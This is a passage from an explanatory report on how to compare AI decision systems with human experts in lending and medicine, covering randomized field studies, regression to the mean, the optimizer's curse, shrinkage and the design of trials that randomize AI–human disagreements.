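The drawback is the cost. Monedo's sample produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. Those extra bad loans would cost about $100,000 under the assumptions Kozodoi and colleagues use to illustrate profits, which are that each loan is $375 and a default loses half of it. A similar experiment with mortgages would be far more expensive.

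### Three comparisons of deployed systems

At the car lender, an algorithm replaced human underwriters for half of the applications. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested the opposite arrangement, in which people could adjust an AI's recommendations. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a third comparison in *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*, based on an AI model from the lending company Upstart. They differ in what they hold equal:

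| | Borrowers compared | Approval volume | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | People who got car loans after random assignment to a human or the algorithm | About equal | Algorithm charged 0.44 points more | Equal, by month of loan |
| Costello and colleagues | All business customers of lenders who could or couldn't easily adjust the AI's credit limits | Total credit about equal | No explicit interest rate | Equal but short |
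| CFPB | The same applicants, assessed by two models | 27% higher with AI | Average interest rate 16% lower with AI | No repayment results |

### Car loans assigned at random

The car lender began its experiment in 2013. It randomly sent each of about 2 million applications to the algorithm or to a human underwriter, with equal probability. About 140,000 applications became loans. The algorithm put the borrower's details into a regression equation, while the human underwriters used guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers.

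The algorithm's loans defaulted 1.6 percentage points less often than the human underwriters' loans, a relative reduction of 6.8%. Their profit as a share of the money invested was 2.7 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 10.2%.

About two in five of the loans were still running, so their profit was partly forecast. But among the roughly 18,900 loans whose full term had passed, the algorithm had a similar advantage, with profit 2.5 points higher and default 1.7 points lower. The comparison also covers loans from the same months, so the algorithm's loans didn't look safer because they were newer.

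The algorithm charges higher interest, which explains some of its extra profit. But higher interest makes a loan harder to repay, so it can't easily explain the algorithm's lower default rate.

The evidence is weakest on the people who didn't get loans. The economist Sasha Indarte (2021), in slides also titled *Rise of the Machines*, notes that the data omit rejected applicants, so nobody can check whether the two sides received similar applications. The lender also had to outbid rivals for each loan, so approvals often didn't lead to loans. The final loans reflect who applied, whom each side approved and which bids won.

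Still, the algorithm ended up with about 49% of the loans, so it didn't get its results by accepting only a few very safe borrowers. If both sides received the same number of applications and made loans of similar size, the algorithm's total profit was about 5% higher. That is a better measure than the 10.2% difference in profit per loan, because a lender could raise that by refusing marginal borrowers who would have been profitable.

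The algorithm's advantage was largest among risky borrowers. Its profit was 5.3 points higher for those with low credit scores and high debts relative to income. But the advantage wasn't limited to marginal cases. In the appendix to *Rise of the Machines*, the algorithm was also 2.6 points ahead among borrowers with high scores and low debts, although the published version of the paper describes the algorithm and the humans as performing similarly on low-risk, less complex loans.

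The way the lender paid its human underwriters probably explains some of their poor results. According to Indarte, they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment linked to how their loans performed. The lender demanded higher interest if a loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters made unusually many loans just below that limit, where they could offer risky borrowers a competitive price, and these are the loans that turned out so badly after 36 months. Replacing the underwriters solved this problem, but paying them differently might have solved part of it too.

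### Letting lenders adjust the AI

Costello and colleagues studied 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All the companies used an AI model from Credit2B that recommended a credit limit for each customer. The researchers randomly gave half of the companies a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limits. The other companies could still depart from the AI's advice, but less easily, so the experiment compares more human discretion with less.

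The slider changed lending decisions. Companies that had it increased their departures from the AI's recommendations by 18% more than the others did. They gave some customers more credit and some less, without lending more in total.

The researchers then compared all of each company's customers, which avoids the trap of judging exceptions against the average loan. At the companies that could use the slider, customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the control group. If these companies had used it to move credit from safe customers to risky ones, their overall results would have been worse.

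The reduction in credit risk came only from private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. For other customers, the slider made no clear difference. This makes sense if people help most when the model has little to go on. (Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board, though the finding that human discretion helps isn't an obvious advertisement for an AI scoring company.)

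Where companies were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on more credit risk than the control group, but their future sales also rose more. A supplier earns a margin on the goods and on any later orders, so its break-even default rate may be higher than the rate the AI uses. Counting only late payments would make these overrides look like mistakes. The experiment was too short to show whether the extra sales made up for the extra risk.

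### Upstart's extra approvals

Upstart's model uses machine learning and unusual data such as education and job history. The company compared it with a hypothetical traditional model that used neither. The AI approved 27% more applicants, and the average interest rate on its approved loans was 16% lower. No loan officers took part, so these figures can't show whether the AI outperforms people.

The CFPB gives no default rates, so its figures don't show whether the additional approvals were good loans. An overall default rate for the AI's loans wouldn't show this either. Suppose the traditional model approves 100 people with a 10% default rate and the AI adds 27 with a 20% rate. The overall rate rises only to 12%. If the lender breaks even at 15%, its loans are profitable overall, but the 27 added loans, about a fifth of the total, lose money on average.

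The lower average interest rate has a similar weakness. It compares two different groups of approved borrowers, so it doesn't show how much less any particular person would pay. The figures also suggest that the additional approvals went disproportionately to better-off people. Approvals rose by 13% among applicants earning less than $50,000, so they must have risen by more than 27% among the rest.

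The CFPB said that the results came from Upstart's own simulations and that it had not replicated them. Upstart nevertheless introduced them with the words "According to the CFPB". The CFPB later announced that Upstart had told it in 2022 of plans to add many new variables to its model, so the old comparison is a poor guide to the current system.

### Officers who overrule the AI

Disagreements between the AI and loan officers can be more common than in the example at the start of this section, which treated them as a small group near the threshold. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that at one Chinese lender to small businesses, the AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024.

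The lender had previously let its AI decide alone. Then regulators capped interest rates, which lowered the break-even default rate because the lender could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults. The AI refused so many applicants that the lender's growth suffered, and the lender brought back human officers who could override the AI.

The officers' loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan, slightly less than the 13,377 yuan that Chen and colleagues estimate for the AI's recommendations. Officers did better than the AI on 52% of loans, but some large losses lowered their average.

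This comparison favors the AI more than it appears to. The AI suggested an amount and an interest rate even for loans it advised refusing, and the study's estimate includes the profit it would have made on those terms. If the company had followed the AI's advice, it would have earned nothing from these borrowers and would have had to use the money elsewhere. The estimate also assumes that borrowers would have repaid just as reliably at the AI's average rate of 18.2% as at the officers' 14.5%. Some would probably have defaulted or gone to another lender.

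To find out whether the overrides were worthwhile, the company would have to compare the profit on those loans with what the money could have earned elsewhere. Chen and colleagues report only that the loans were less profitable than those the AI had also approved, as one would expect of marginal borrowers. The study also leaves out 6,730 loans that had not yet matured, nearly a quarter of the year's approvals, and has no data on applicants whom the officers refused.

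It is more informative about when officers do well. Relative to the AI's estimated profit, their results were better by about 0.9% of the loan when their notes mentioned that the borrower's family would help with repayment, and worse by about 1% when the officer and borrower came from the same hometown. Hometown ties hurt results less after the company began to give default rates equal weight in officers' evaluations, which again suggests that some bad overrides come from incentives.

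A more direct test changes how officers treat the AI's advice. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations.

Another approach is to randomize which loans people review. The online lender LendingClub randomly selects some borrowers for verification, so its staff can revise the AI's decision. *Second Opinions*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, compares borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles and finds that human review led to significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' changes also predicted default better than the AI's score did alone. The paper attributes this to reviewers spotting hidden risks, and argues that the higher rates did not themselves cause the defaults.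 The evidence that review raised rates is stronger than the evidence about predicting default, because borrowers were selected for review at random but reviewers chose whose rates to raise.

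## Regression to the mean when extreme cases or people are selected

A lender that wants to check its overrides will probably start with the loans where the officer and the model were furthest apart, or with the officers whose borrowers defaulted most. Both approaches select extreme scores, which are usually partly due to luck. When the same cases or people are measured again, the luck is different, so they tend to look less extreme. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

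The effect can be very large. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) reports two years of costs for chronically ill members of a health plan. The most expensive fifth cost an average of $20,000 to $27,000 in the first year, depending on their disease, and $7,000 to $10,000 in the second. The least expensive fifth went from an average of under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000. The plan had no program for managing these diseases at the time. If it had started one for the most expensive patients after the first year, the program would have seemed to cut their costs by half or more.

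For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected change is:

> regression to the mean = C × σ × (1 − ρ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, ρ is the correlation between the first and second measurements, and C is how many standard deviations the selected group starts from the average. For the top or bottom fifth, C is 1.4. In Linden's simulation, costs had a standard deviation of $1,350, and the top fifth fell by $1,417 when the correlation was 0.25 but only $473 when it was 0.75. The formula can be very inaccurate for skewed data. In real data on 34 untreated people with poor physical health scores, it predicted an improvement of 3.4 points, but they improved by 8.3.

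### The largest gaps between AI and human

Suppose an AI and a doctor each estimate a patient's risk of a disease, and each estimate is the true risk plus independent random error, or noise. Let g be the AI's estimate minus the doctor's. Then:

> AI's expected error = g × AI's noise variance ÷ (AI's noise variance + doctor's noise variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical error. If the AI's and the doctor's estimates are equally noisy, each accounts for half of the gap between them on average. When the AI's estimate is 30% and the doctor's is 10%, the AI's is on average 10 points too high and the doctor's 10 points too low, so the best guess is 20%.

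If the hospital treats anyone with a risk above 15%, the AI estimates that these patients are 15 points over the threshold, but on average they are only 5 points over. Overriding the doctor is still worthwhile, but the AI overstates the gain by 10 points, or half the gap. If the threshold is 25%, the AI still predicts a gain, but overriding the doctor does harm on average. The expected error grows with the gap, so a hospital that reviews only the largest gaps will pick the cases where the AI overstates the gain most.

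Checking the AI's scores against outcomes doesn't rule this out. Suppose the AI gives 300 patients a score of 30%, and the doctor puts 100 of them at 10%, 100 at 30% and 100 at 50%. By the same reasoning, the true rates in the three groups are 20%, 30% and 40%. The AI's score is exactly right on average across the 300 patients, but wrong for both groups where the doctor disagrees.

Unequal noise moves the best guess toward the more precise party. Errors that overlap can move it further. If the correlation between the two parties' errors is r, the formula needs r × AI's standard deviation × doctor's standard deviation subtracted once from the top and twice from the bottom. For the same pair of estimates, 30% and 10%:

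| AI's typical error | Doctor's typical error | Correlation of errors | AI's share of the gap | Best guess of the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 10 points | 10 points | 0.4 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 points | 10 points | 0 | 20% | 26% |
| 5 points | 10 points | 0.4 | 6% | 29% |
| 10 points | 5 points | 0 | 80% | 14% |
| 10 points | 5 points | 0.4 | 94% | 11% |

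When the noise is equal, correlation makes large gaps rarer but otherwise makes no difference. When one party is much noisier, correlation means a large gap is nearly always caused by that party's noise. A hospital that doesn't know how noisy its AI and doctors are can't tell which row applies, so the right answer to the same disagreement could be anywhere from 11% to 29%.

### The worst readers

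If fifty radiologists all have a true accuracy of exactly 90% and their hospital group checks 200 cases from each, chance alone will give their measured accuracy a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The bottom five will therefore average about 86.3%, or 3.7 points below their true accuracy.

The hospital group gives those five an AI tool that has no effect. On their next 200 cases they average 90%, as they would have without it. In a before-and-after report, the AI would appear to have raised accuracy by 3.7 points and cut errors by more than a quarter.

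Regression to the mean can also affect whole hospitals. Managers tend to buy a new system after a bad year, and the year after a bad one is usually better, so a vendor could truthfully report that its customers improved even if the system had no effect. Linden writes that commercial disease-management companies have long argued for judging their programs without a control group, even though regression was known to make such programs look more effective than they were.

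Real readers differ in accuracy, so a poor result is only partly luck. If the fifty readers' true accuracies also had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the correlation between one period and the next would be 0.5. The bottom five would then score about 5 points below average in the first period and recover about half of that in the next without any help.

Comparisons between the AI and individual readers have the same problem. An AI with a true accuracy of 88% is worse than all fifty of the identical readers, but it would seem to beat about seven of them. An AI with a true accuracy of 92% is better than all of them, and about seven would seem to beat it. (This is why the study of 62 bail judges allowed for chance before estimating how many did worse than the algorithm.)

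Performance is even harder to judge in breast screening, because cancers are rare. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* (Burnside, Lin and colleagues, 2014) followed four US radiologists for three years. Two of them fell below the minimum acceptable detection rate in one year, although all four were clearly adequate over the whole period. A radiologist who finds cancer at the typical rate of 4.4 per 1,000 women has to read 2,770 mammograms before a hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is above the minimum of 2.4. The average US radiologist who reads mammograms reads 1,777 a year. A hospital that introduces an AI after one poor year could easily credit the AI with a recovery that was only regression to the mean.

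### Whether weak readers gain most from AI

A careless analysis will nearly always find that AI helps the weakest radiologists most, a result that seems obvious. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested whether it does, using 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

In its main analysis, a study of radiologists used separate cases to measure each radiologist's error without AI and improvement with it, and found no statistically significant association between the two. To show why the separation mattered, the study then measured both on the same cases. Each extra point of error was now associated with about 0.3 points more improvement. This result was highly significant but misleading, because improvement is the error without AI minus the error with it, so an unlucky reading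 without AI raises both numbers.

The main analysis in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) included all 227 radiologists from the experiment and measured each one's ability with the case being scored left out. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.34 percentage points more from the AI. This difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), which doesn't prove that there is no association between accuracy and benefit from the AI.

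The figure rose to 0.69 points and became significant when Martin compared radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well. That would be a substantial difference, since the average gain was only 0.52 points, but it was not significant in a 140-person subsample meant to resemble the one Yu and colleagues used. Weak readers may well gain more from AI, but the evidence is much weaker than the same-case analysis suggests.

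### The best threshold, subgroup or version

Selecting the best performer creates the same error in the other direction. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The option with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

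Suppose three options are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be too high by 0.85 on average. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because the best option then wins without needing luck. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives these figures:

| Distance between the options' true values | Chance of picking the best | Expected disappointment |
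|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

(The original paper understated the problem. It gave 0.22 for a distance of 1, less than half the correct figure.)

The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. With ten equal options it is 1.5 standard errors, and with thirty it is about 2. In the 1,000-case clinic example, the AI's lead over the doctors had a standard error of about 1 point. If that clinic tried ten versions of an AI, none of them truly better than its doctors, the best version would show a lead of about 1.5 points, and at least one version would have a 22% chance of passing McNemar's test in the AI's favor. These figures assume independent results. In practice the versions would be compared with the same doctors and share many errors, so the effect would be smaller.

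In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, which ranked 173 AI models on 500 software tasks. They repeatedly drew random sets of the tasks, ranked the models again on each set, and measured how far each new winner's score exceeded its original score. By this method, the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. An error of that size matters because 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller. A hospital that chose the top-scoring AI from a test of a few hundred cases could overestimate its performance in the same way.

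Picking a threshold also means choosing among options. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, drew thousands of simulated studies from the records of 44,503 people who had filled in a depression questionnaire. In each, they picked the cutoff that maximized the Youden index and calculated the questionnaire's sensitivity on the same people. That overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points in studies of 100 people and 1.8 points in studies of 1,000. Using a cutoff fixed in advance removed the bias.

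No AI was involved, but a researcher who tunes an AI's threshold on the test cases gives it the same kind of unfair advantage. The doctors in the study don't get this advantage, because nobody goes back and picks the level of caution that would have given them the best score on those cases.

Regression to the mean also affects subgroups chosen for their results. In the urgent-care study by Zeltzer and colleagues, the AI's lead over doctors was largest for urinary symptoms, one of five symptom groups. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that lead, but because it was the largest of the five, a clinic that let the AI override doctors only for urinary symptoms should expect a somewhat smaller one.

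### Testing 584 doctors one at a time

Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, tried to find out which doctors an algorithm should replace without picking those who had merely been unlucky. They used data from free checkups in China for couples planning a pregnancy. Doctors had labeled each couple's pregnancy as normal or risky, and the records showed whether the birth was normal or abnormal. The study covered 584 doctors who had each assessed more than 300 couples.

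Most doctors see too few abnormal births for their individual sensitivity, the share of abnormal births they flag, to be measured precisely. The median doctor had about 400 births in the data used for the comparison, and about 5% of births were abnormal, so that doctor would have had roughly 21 abnormal cases. A doctor who flagged 5 of those 21 would have a measured sensitivity of 24%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 42%. The false-alarm rate, the share of normal births that the doctor flagged, can be measured much more precisely because normal births are so much more common. If it were 21%, the interval would run from about 17% to 25%.

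The algorithm can run at any threshold, and each threshold gives it a different sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Plotting these pairs produces what statisticians call an ROC curve. A doctor whose own pair of rates lies below the curve seems worse than the algorithm, but may just have been unlucky. Feng and colleagues therefore required stronger evidence:

1. Work out the range of true rates that fits the doctor's record, with 95% confidence.
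2. Look for a single threshold at which the algorithm would have both a higher sensitivity and a lower false-alarm rate than every point in that range.
3. Replace the doctor only if such a threshold exists.

They also tried a less cautious Bayesian version, which replaces a doctor if some threshold has at least a 95% probability of beating the doctor on both rates. They then measured the results on the 30% of cases that they had set aside:

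| | Doctors replaced | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors only | 0 | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| Cautious test | 175 (30.0%) | 29.7% to 33.3% | 18.4% to 20.2% |
| Bayesian test | 269 (46.1%) | 33.2% | 18.6% |

(The cautious test gives ranges because several thresholds qualify for each replaced doctor.)

Regression to the mean can't explain these gains. A doctor who had only been unlucky in the first set of cases would have done better in the second, and the algorithm's advantage would have disappeared. There were also far more replacements than the 29 or so that a 5% error rate would produce among 584 doctors.

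The 46.1% is the share of doctors for whom the evidence was strong enough to replace them, not the share who were worse than the algorithm. Doctors with more patients were more likely to be replaced, largely because their records were more precise. Feng and colleagues point out that this favors junior doctors, who aren't replaced until they have seen enough patients to fail the test.

The result depends heavily on which side bears the burden of proof. When Feng and colleagues made the algorithm the default and kept only doctors who were clearly better, 6 or 7 of the 584 remained. For more than half of the doctors, the data couldn't show whether the doctor or the algorithm was better.

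The doctors were also a weak baseline. Their sensitivity was 22.6%, and flagging 21% of couples at random would give about 21%. They may have been better than this suggests, because if a doctor's warning led a couple to get treatment and the baby was born healthy, the study counts the warning as a false alarm. The researchers set the test cases aside, but these came from the same two years as the rest, so the results don't show how the algorithm would do later.

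Feng and colleagues also warn against comparing an algorithm with the average doctor. Suppose an algorithm has a sensitivity of 50% at a false-alarm rate of 10%, 77% at 30%, and 90% at 50%. One doctor matches it at the first point and another at the last. Their average is a sensitivity of 70% at a false-alarm rate of 30%, which is 7 points below the algorithm's, even though neither doctor is worse than the algorithm. This happens because the curve of sensitivity against false-alarm rate bends, so the average of doctors who match the algorithm at different points always falls below its curve.

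### Shrinking the estimates

The usual correction is to move each noisy score toward the group average, by more if the score is less reliable. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

> shrunken score = group average + reliability × (measured score − group average)
>
> reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + noise variance)

Researchers can estimate the variance of the true scores by subtracting the variance expected from noise from the variance of the measured scores. For the fifty identical readers, this leaves almost nothing, so the reliability is near zero and every reader's estimate moves to about 90%.

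If the readers' true accuracies vary as much as the noise does, the reliability is 0.5, and a reader who scored 84% has an estimated true accuracy of 87%. With 800 cases per reader instead of 200, the reliability rises to 0.8 and the estimate falls to 85.2%.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment of this kind for the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a paper published a year after theirs that took a similar approach to much the same problem. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a newer form of shrinkage reduced the bias more than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when some of its assumptions were badly wrong.

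Shrinkage can be unfair to individuals. It pulls a truly exceptional reader's score toward the group average along with everyone else's. The result also depends on who is in the group, so a trainee's score should probably move toward the average for trainees, not for the whole department.

Fresh data avoids these choices. The hospital selects its worst readers, best threshold or best AI on one set of cases and measures performance on another, as Feng and colleagues did. The resulting figure is not biased by the selection, but the selection itself is no better, and holding cases back leaves fewer to select with. The two remedies also work well together. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's original score was off by an average of 2.38 points, and their correction reduced this to 0.73.

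### When people get credit for regression

Regression to the mean can also favor humans, if they overrule only the AI's most extreme scores. Suppose patients' true risks average 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the noise in the AI's scores has the same standard deviation. The scores' reliability is then 0.5, so patients with a score of 30% have an average true risk of about 20%.

The hospital treats anyone with a risk above 25%. A doctor who thinks 30% is always too high, and overrules every such score without looking at the patient, will be right on average. The hospital's records will show that patients did better when the doctor overruled the AI, and the hospital may conclude that the doctor noticed something the AI missed.

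To find out, the hospital should compare patients with the same score. Say the AI gave 200 patients a score of 30%, and the doctor overruled it for half of them:

| | Overruled patients who had the disease | Other patients who had the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor knew nothing extra | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Doctor had useful information | 12 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

The doctor was right to overrule the AI in both rows. But in the first row, the hospital should also have overruled the AI for the other 100 patients, and could do so automatically by shrinking the AI's scores. In the second row, the doctor chose the right patients to overrule it on, and no correction to the scores alone could have identified them.

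## How to design a sound comparison

Most of the errors described so far are easier to prevent than to correct. Once a doctor has seen the AI's answer, nobody can find out what the doctor would have decided alone. An evaluator therefore has to make several design choices before the first case arrives.

### Choosing the alternative to beat

The evaluator should start by writing down the decision the study has to inform, such as "Should the AI's answer replace the doctor's when the AI's score is above 90%?" This question specifies which cases the AI may override and leaves the rest to the doctor, whereas "Is the AI better than our doctors?" is too vague.

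The alternative to letting the AI override a human is often a human who has seen the AI's advice, because a hospital that owns the software can show that advice to its doctors. Doctors who see the advice may do better or worse than the AI alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles in which people with an algorithm's help beat both the algorithm and unaided people only 16 times.

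The kind of advice people receive also matters, because an AI that outperforms people given badly designed advice might not outperform people given better advice. In McLaughlin and Spiess's online experiment, participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. The most useful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. Participants who were given it did better than both unaided participants and the best algorithm alone.

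The evaluator should then fix the AI's version and threshold, the weight given to each kind of error, the subgroups, and the smallest lead that would justify a change. Registering these choices publicly before anyone sees an outcome stops the evaluator from picking whichever threshold or subgroup happened to do best.

### Recording every case

A usable log takes five steps:

1. Enter every eligible case as it arrives, before the human or the AI has judged it.
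2. Have the human record a decision without seeing the AI's.
3. Store the AI's version, score and decision, or the fact that it declined to answer.
4. If the alternative is a human with AI advice, show the advice and record the human's decision again.
5. Record which decision took effect and what happened afterwards.

Cases that the AI declines have to stay in the log. Suppose an AI answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 760 right, or 95%. Doctors get 744 of the same 800 right, and 160 of the 200 that the AI declined. If the AI decided the 800 cases and doctors decided the other 200, the hospital would get 920 decisions right instead of 904, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. Comparing the AI's 95% with the doctors' 90.4% on all cases would make the gain look like 4.6 points.

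Asking people for a decision before showing them the AI's advice may affect their final decision. Once they have committed to an answer, they may think harder, or may be less willing to change their minds. The evaluator can check for this by skipping the initial decision in a random share of cases and seeing whether the final decisions differ.

If the truth is known, the study should report four counts: cases where both the AI and the human were right, where only the AI was, where only the human was, and where neither was. Readers can use these counts to calculate both accuracies and the win rate and to run McNemar's test, but they can't recover the counts from a win rate. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the study should give the counts separately for people with and without the condition.

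### When the truth can be checked whatever anyone decided

A later scan can show whether a bone was broken, whatever the radiologist and the AI thought at the time. In cases like this, the evaluator should check every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, as the K Health study did. Each party's accuracy is then:

> accuracy = (disagreements it got right + all agreements × share of sampled agreements that were right) ÷ all cases

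At the first clinic in the 1,000-case example, the AI was right in 60 disagreements and the doctors in 40. Suppose the evaluator checks 180 of the 900 agreements and finds that 172 were right. The AI's accuracy is (60 + 900 × 172/180) ÷ 1,000 = 92%, and the doctors' is (40 + 860) ÷ 1,000 = 90%. Checking only a sample of agreements adds a margin of error of about 2.4 points to each accuracy, but none to the AI's lead.

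To estimate sensitivity, the evaluator should sample separately from the cases both parties flagged and the cases both cleared. In the FDA's example of two tests on 220 people, both tests cleared 171 people, six of whom had the condition. An evaluator who checked a random 57 of the 171 would expect to find two of the six. If the sample did contain two, counting each three times would give the correct total of six and the new test's true sensitivity of 86.3%. But a sample this small would include none of the six about one time in twelve, so rare conditions need larger samples.

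Auditing cases where the AI and the human agreed also helps with blinding. Adjudicators who receive only disagreements know that either the AI or the human was wrong in each case. Mixing in agreements, and removing both decisions from every file, makes them judge the case itself.

### When the outcome depends on the decision

No audit can show how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. The remedy is to decide by coin toss whether to carry out the judge's decision or the algorithm's whenever the two disagree.

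Take the court from the bail example, with 1,000 defendants. Both the judge and the algorithm would release 700 of them, only the judge would release another 100, and only the algorithm would release a different 100. After the coin tosses, about 50 people from each group of 100 go free. Suppose that 15 of the judge's 50 commit misconduct and 10 of the algorithm's 50 do. Chance decided who went free, so the evaluator can double these figures to estimate that 30 of the judge's 100 and 20 of the algorithm's 100 would have committed misconduct. Adding the 84 cases of misconduct among the 700 to each estimate gives a misconduct rate of 14.3% for the judge's 800 releases and 13% for the algorithm's 800.

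With so few people, that difference could easily be luck. The court would need about 5,900 defendants to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, partly because half of the people in each group stay in jail and the court can't observe how they would have behaved if released.

Medicine has a precedent for this design. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) describes the FOAM study, which compared two ways of checking whether a woman's fallopian tubes are open. Women had both tests. If the results differed, the researchers randomly chose which result would guide treatment, and then counted pregnancies.

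### How many cases a trial needs

Randomizing only the cases where the AI and the doctor disagree saves a lot of work. If both would operate, the patient has the operation whichever of them is in charge. Including such patients adds noise without adding anything to the difference between the two groups.

Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, give the standard formula for the size of each group. Let A be the share of good outcomes when the hospital follows the AI, H the share when it follows the human, and M the average of the two:

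> cases per group = [1.96 × √(2M(1 − M)) + 0.84 × √(A(1 − A) + H(1 − H))]² ÷ (A − H)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

If patients at the first clinic do well exactly when they get the right decision, A is 60% and H is 40% among disagreements, so each group needs 97 patients, or 194 in total. Disagreements make up a tenth of cases, so the clinic has to log about 1,940 cases. If it randomized everyone without separating out the disagreements, it would need about 6,430 patients, because it would be comparing 92% with 90%.

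Both assumptions behind the 194 are generous to the AI's supporters. The table shows what happens if the doctors see the AI's advice first and change their minds as often as people did in Berger and colleagues' experiments, or if the right decision only improves the patient's chances:

| | Good outcomes in disagreements: following AI / doctors | Disagreements to randomize | Cases to log | Cases if everyone is randomized |
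|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clinic | 60% / 40% | 194 | 1,940 | 6,430 |
| Doctors see the AI's advice first | 55% / 45% | 696 | 9,700 | 41,700 |
| Right decision raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 80% | 72% / 68% | 4,120 | 41,200 | 334,500 |

Many hospitals couldn't run the study in the last row even with the shortcut. They would do better to measure whether the decisions were right, if they can, and rely on other research to estimate how much a right decision helps.

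The inputs to a sample size calculation are also guesses. Elzner and colleagues suggest recalculating the sample size partway through the trial, using the overall success rate without revealing which group is doing better. In their simulations, this kept the trial's power on target without producing extra false positives, whereas fixed-size trials tended to be too large or too small.

### When the shortcut fails

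Randomizing disagreements tests the AI's decisions one case at a time. It can't show what happens when people know that the AI may override them.

Suppose a hospital lets the AI override doctors in 5% of cases, and the AI is right in 70% of those while the doctors are right in the other 30%. The overrides raise overall accuracy by 2 percentage points. But if the doctors come to rely on the AI to catch their mistakes and get 3 points worse on the other 95% of cases, overall accuracy falls by 2.85 points, more than the overrides gained. A trial that required doctors to make a careful decision about every patient would miss this decline.

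People also adjust to the tool over time. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, warns that a trial's results may depend on reactions that later change. For example, advisers may rely on a tool less if it begins to raise more false alarms.

Even in the trial, staff may treat a patient differently because they know the diagnosis is in dispute. Hot and colleagues describe a design that avoids this, in which every patient has both tests but the treating staff see only one result, chosen at random. A hospital could do the same if one team makes the diagnosis and another treats the patient. Because both results are recorded, the researchers can still analyze only the patients whose results disagree. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, add that assigning patients before the tests avoids selection bias.

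If the concern is that people will work differently, the evaluator has to randomize people or workplaces instead of cases. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes several designs:

| Design | What chance decides | Main weakness for testing overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved | Which cases get the AI, for each person | Habits carry over between cases |
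| Crossover | The order in which each person works with and without the AI | Habits carry over between periods |
| Parallel | Which people work with the AI throughout | Needs many people |
| Stepped wedge | When each workplace starts using the AI | Other changes over time can look like effects of the AI |

The last two designs need more cases than the formula gives, because cases handled by the same doctor tend to resemble each other. They are still worth using when the override would change everyone's job. MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, likewise compared two whole ways of working, although it randomized women instead of radiologists.

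### An experiment in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2026) show in *Better Together?* that judging an AI by how often people follow it can be misleading. They studied a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of being placed in foster care within two years. The algorithm relied mostly on the family's history with the agency and did not use the new allegation.

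The researchers randomly chose which households' scores teams could see, in a trial covering 4,681 children. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The researchers measured harm to the children using statewide hospital records and left out the first 30 days, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

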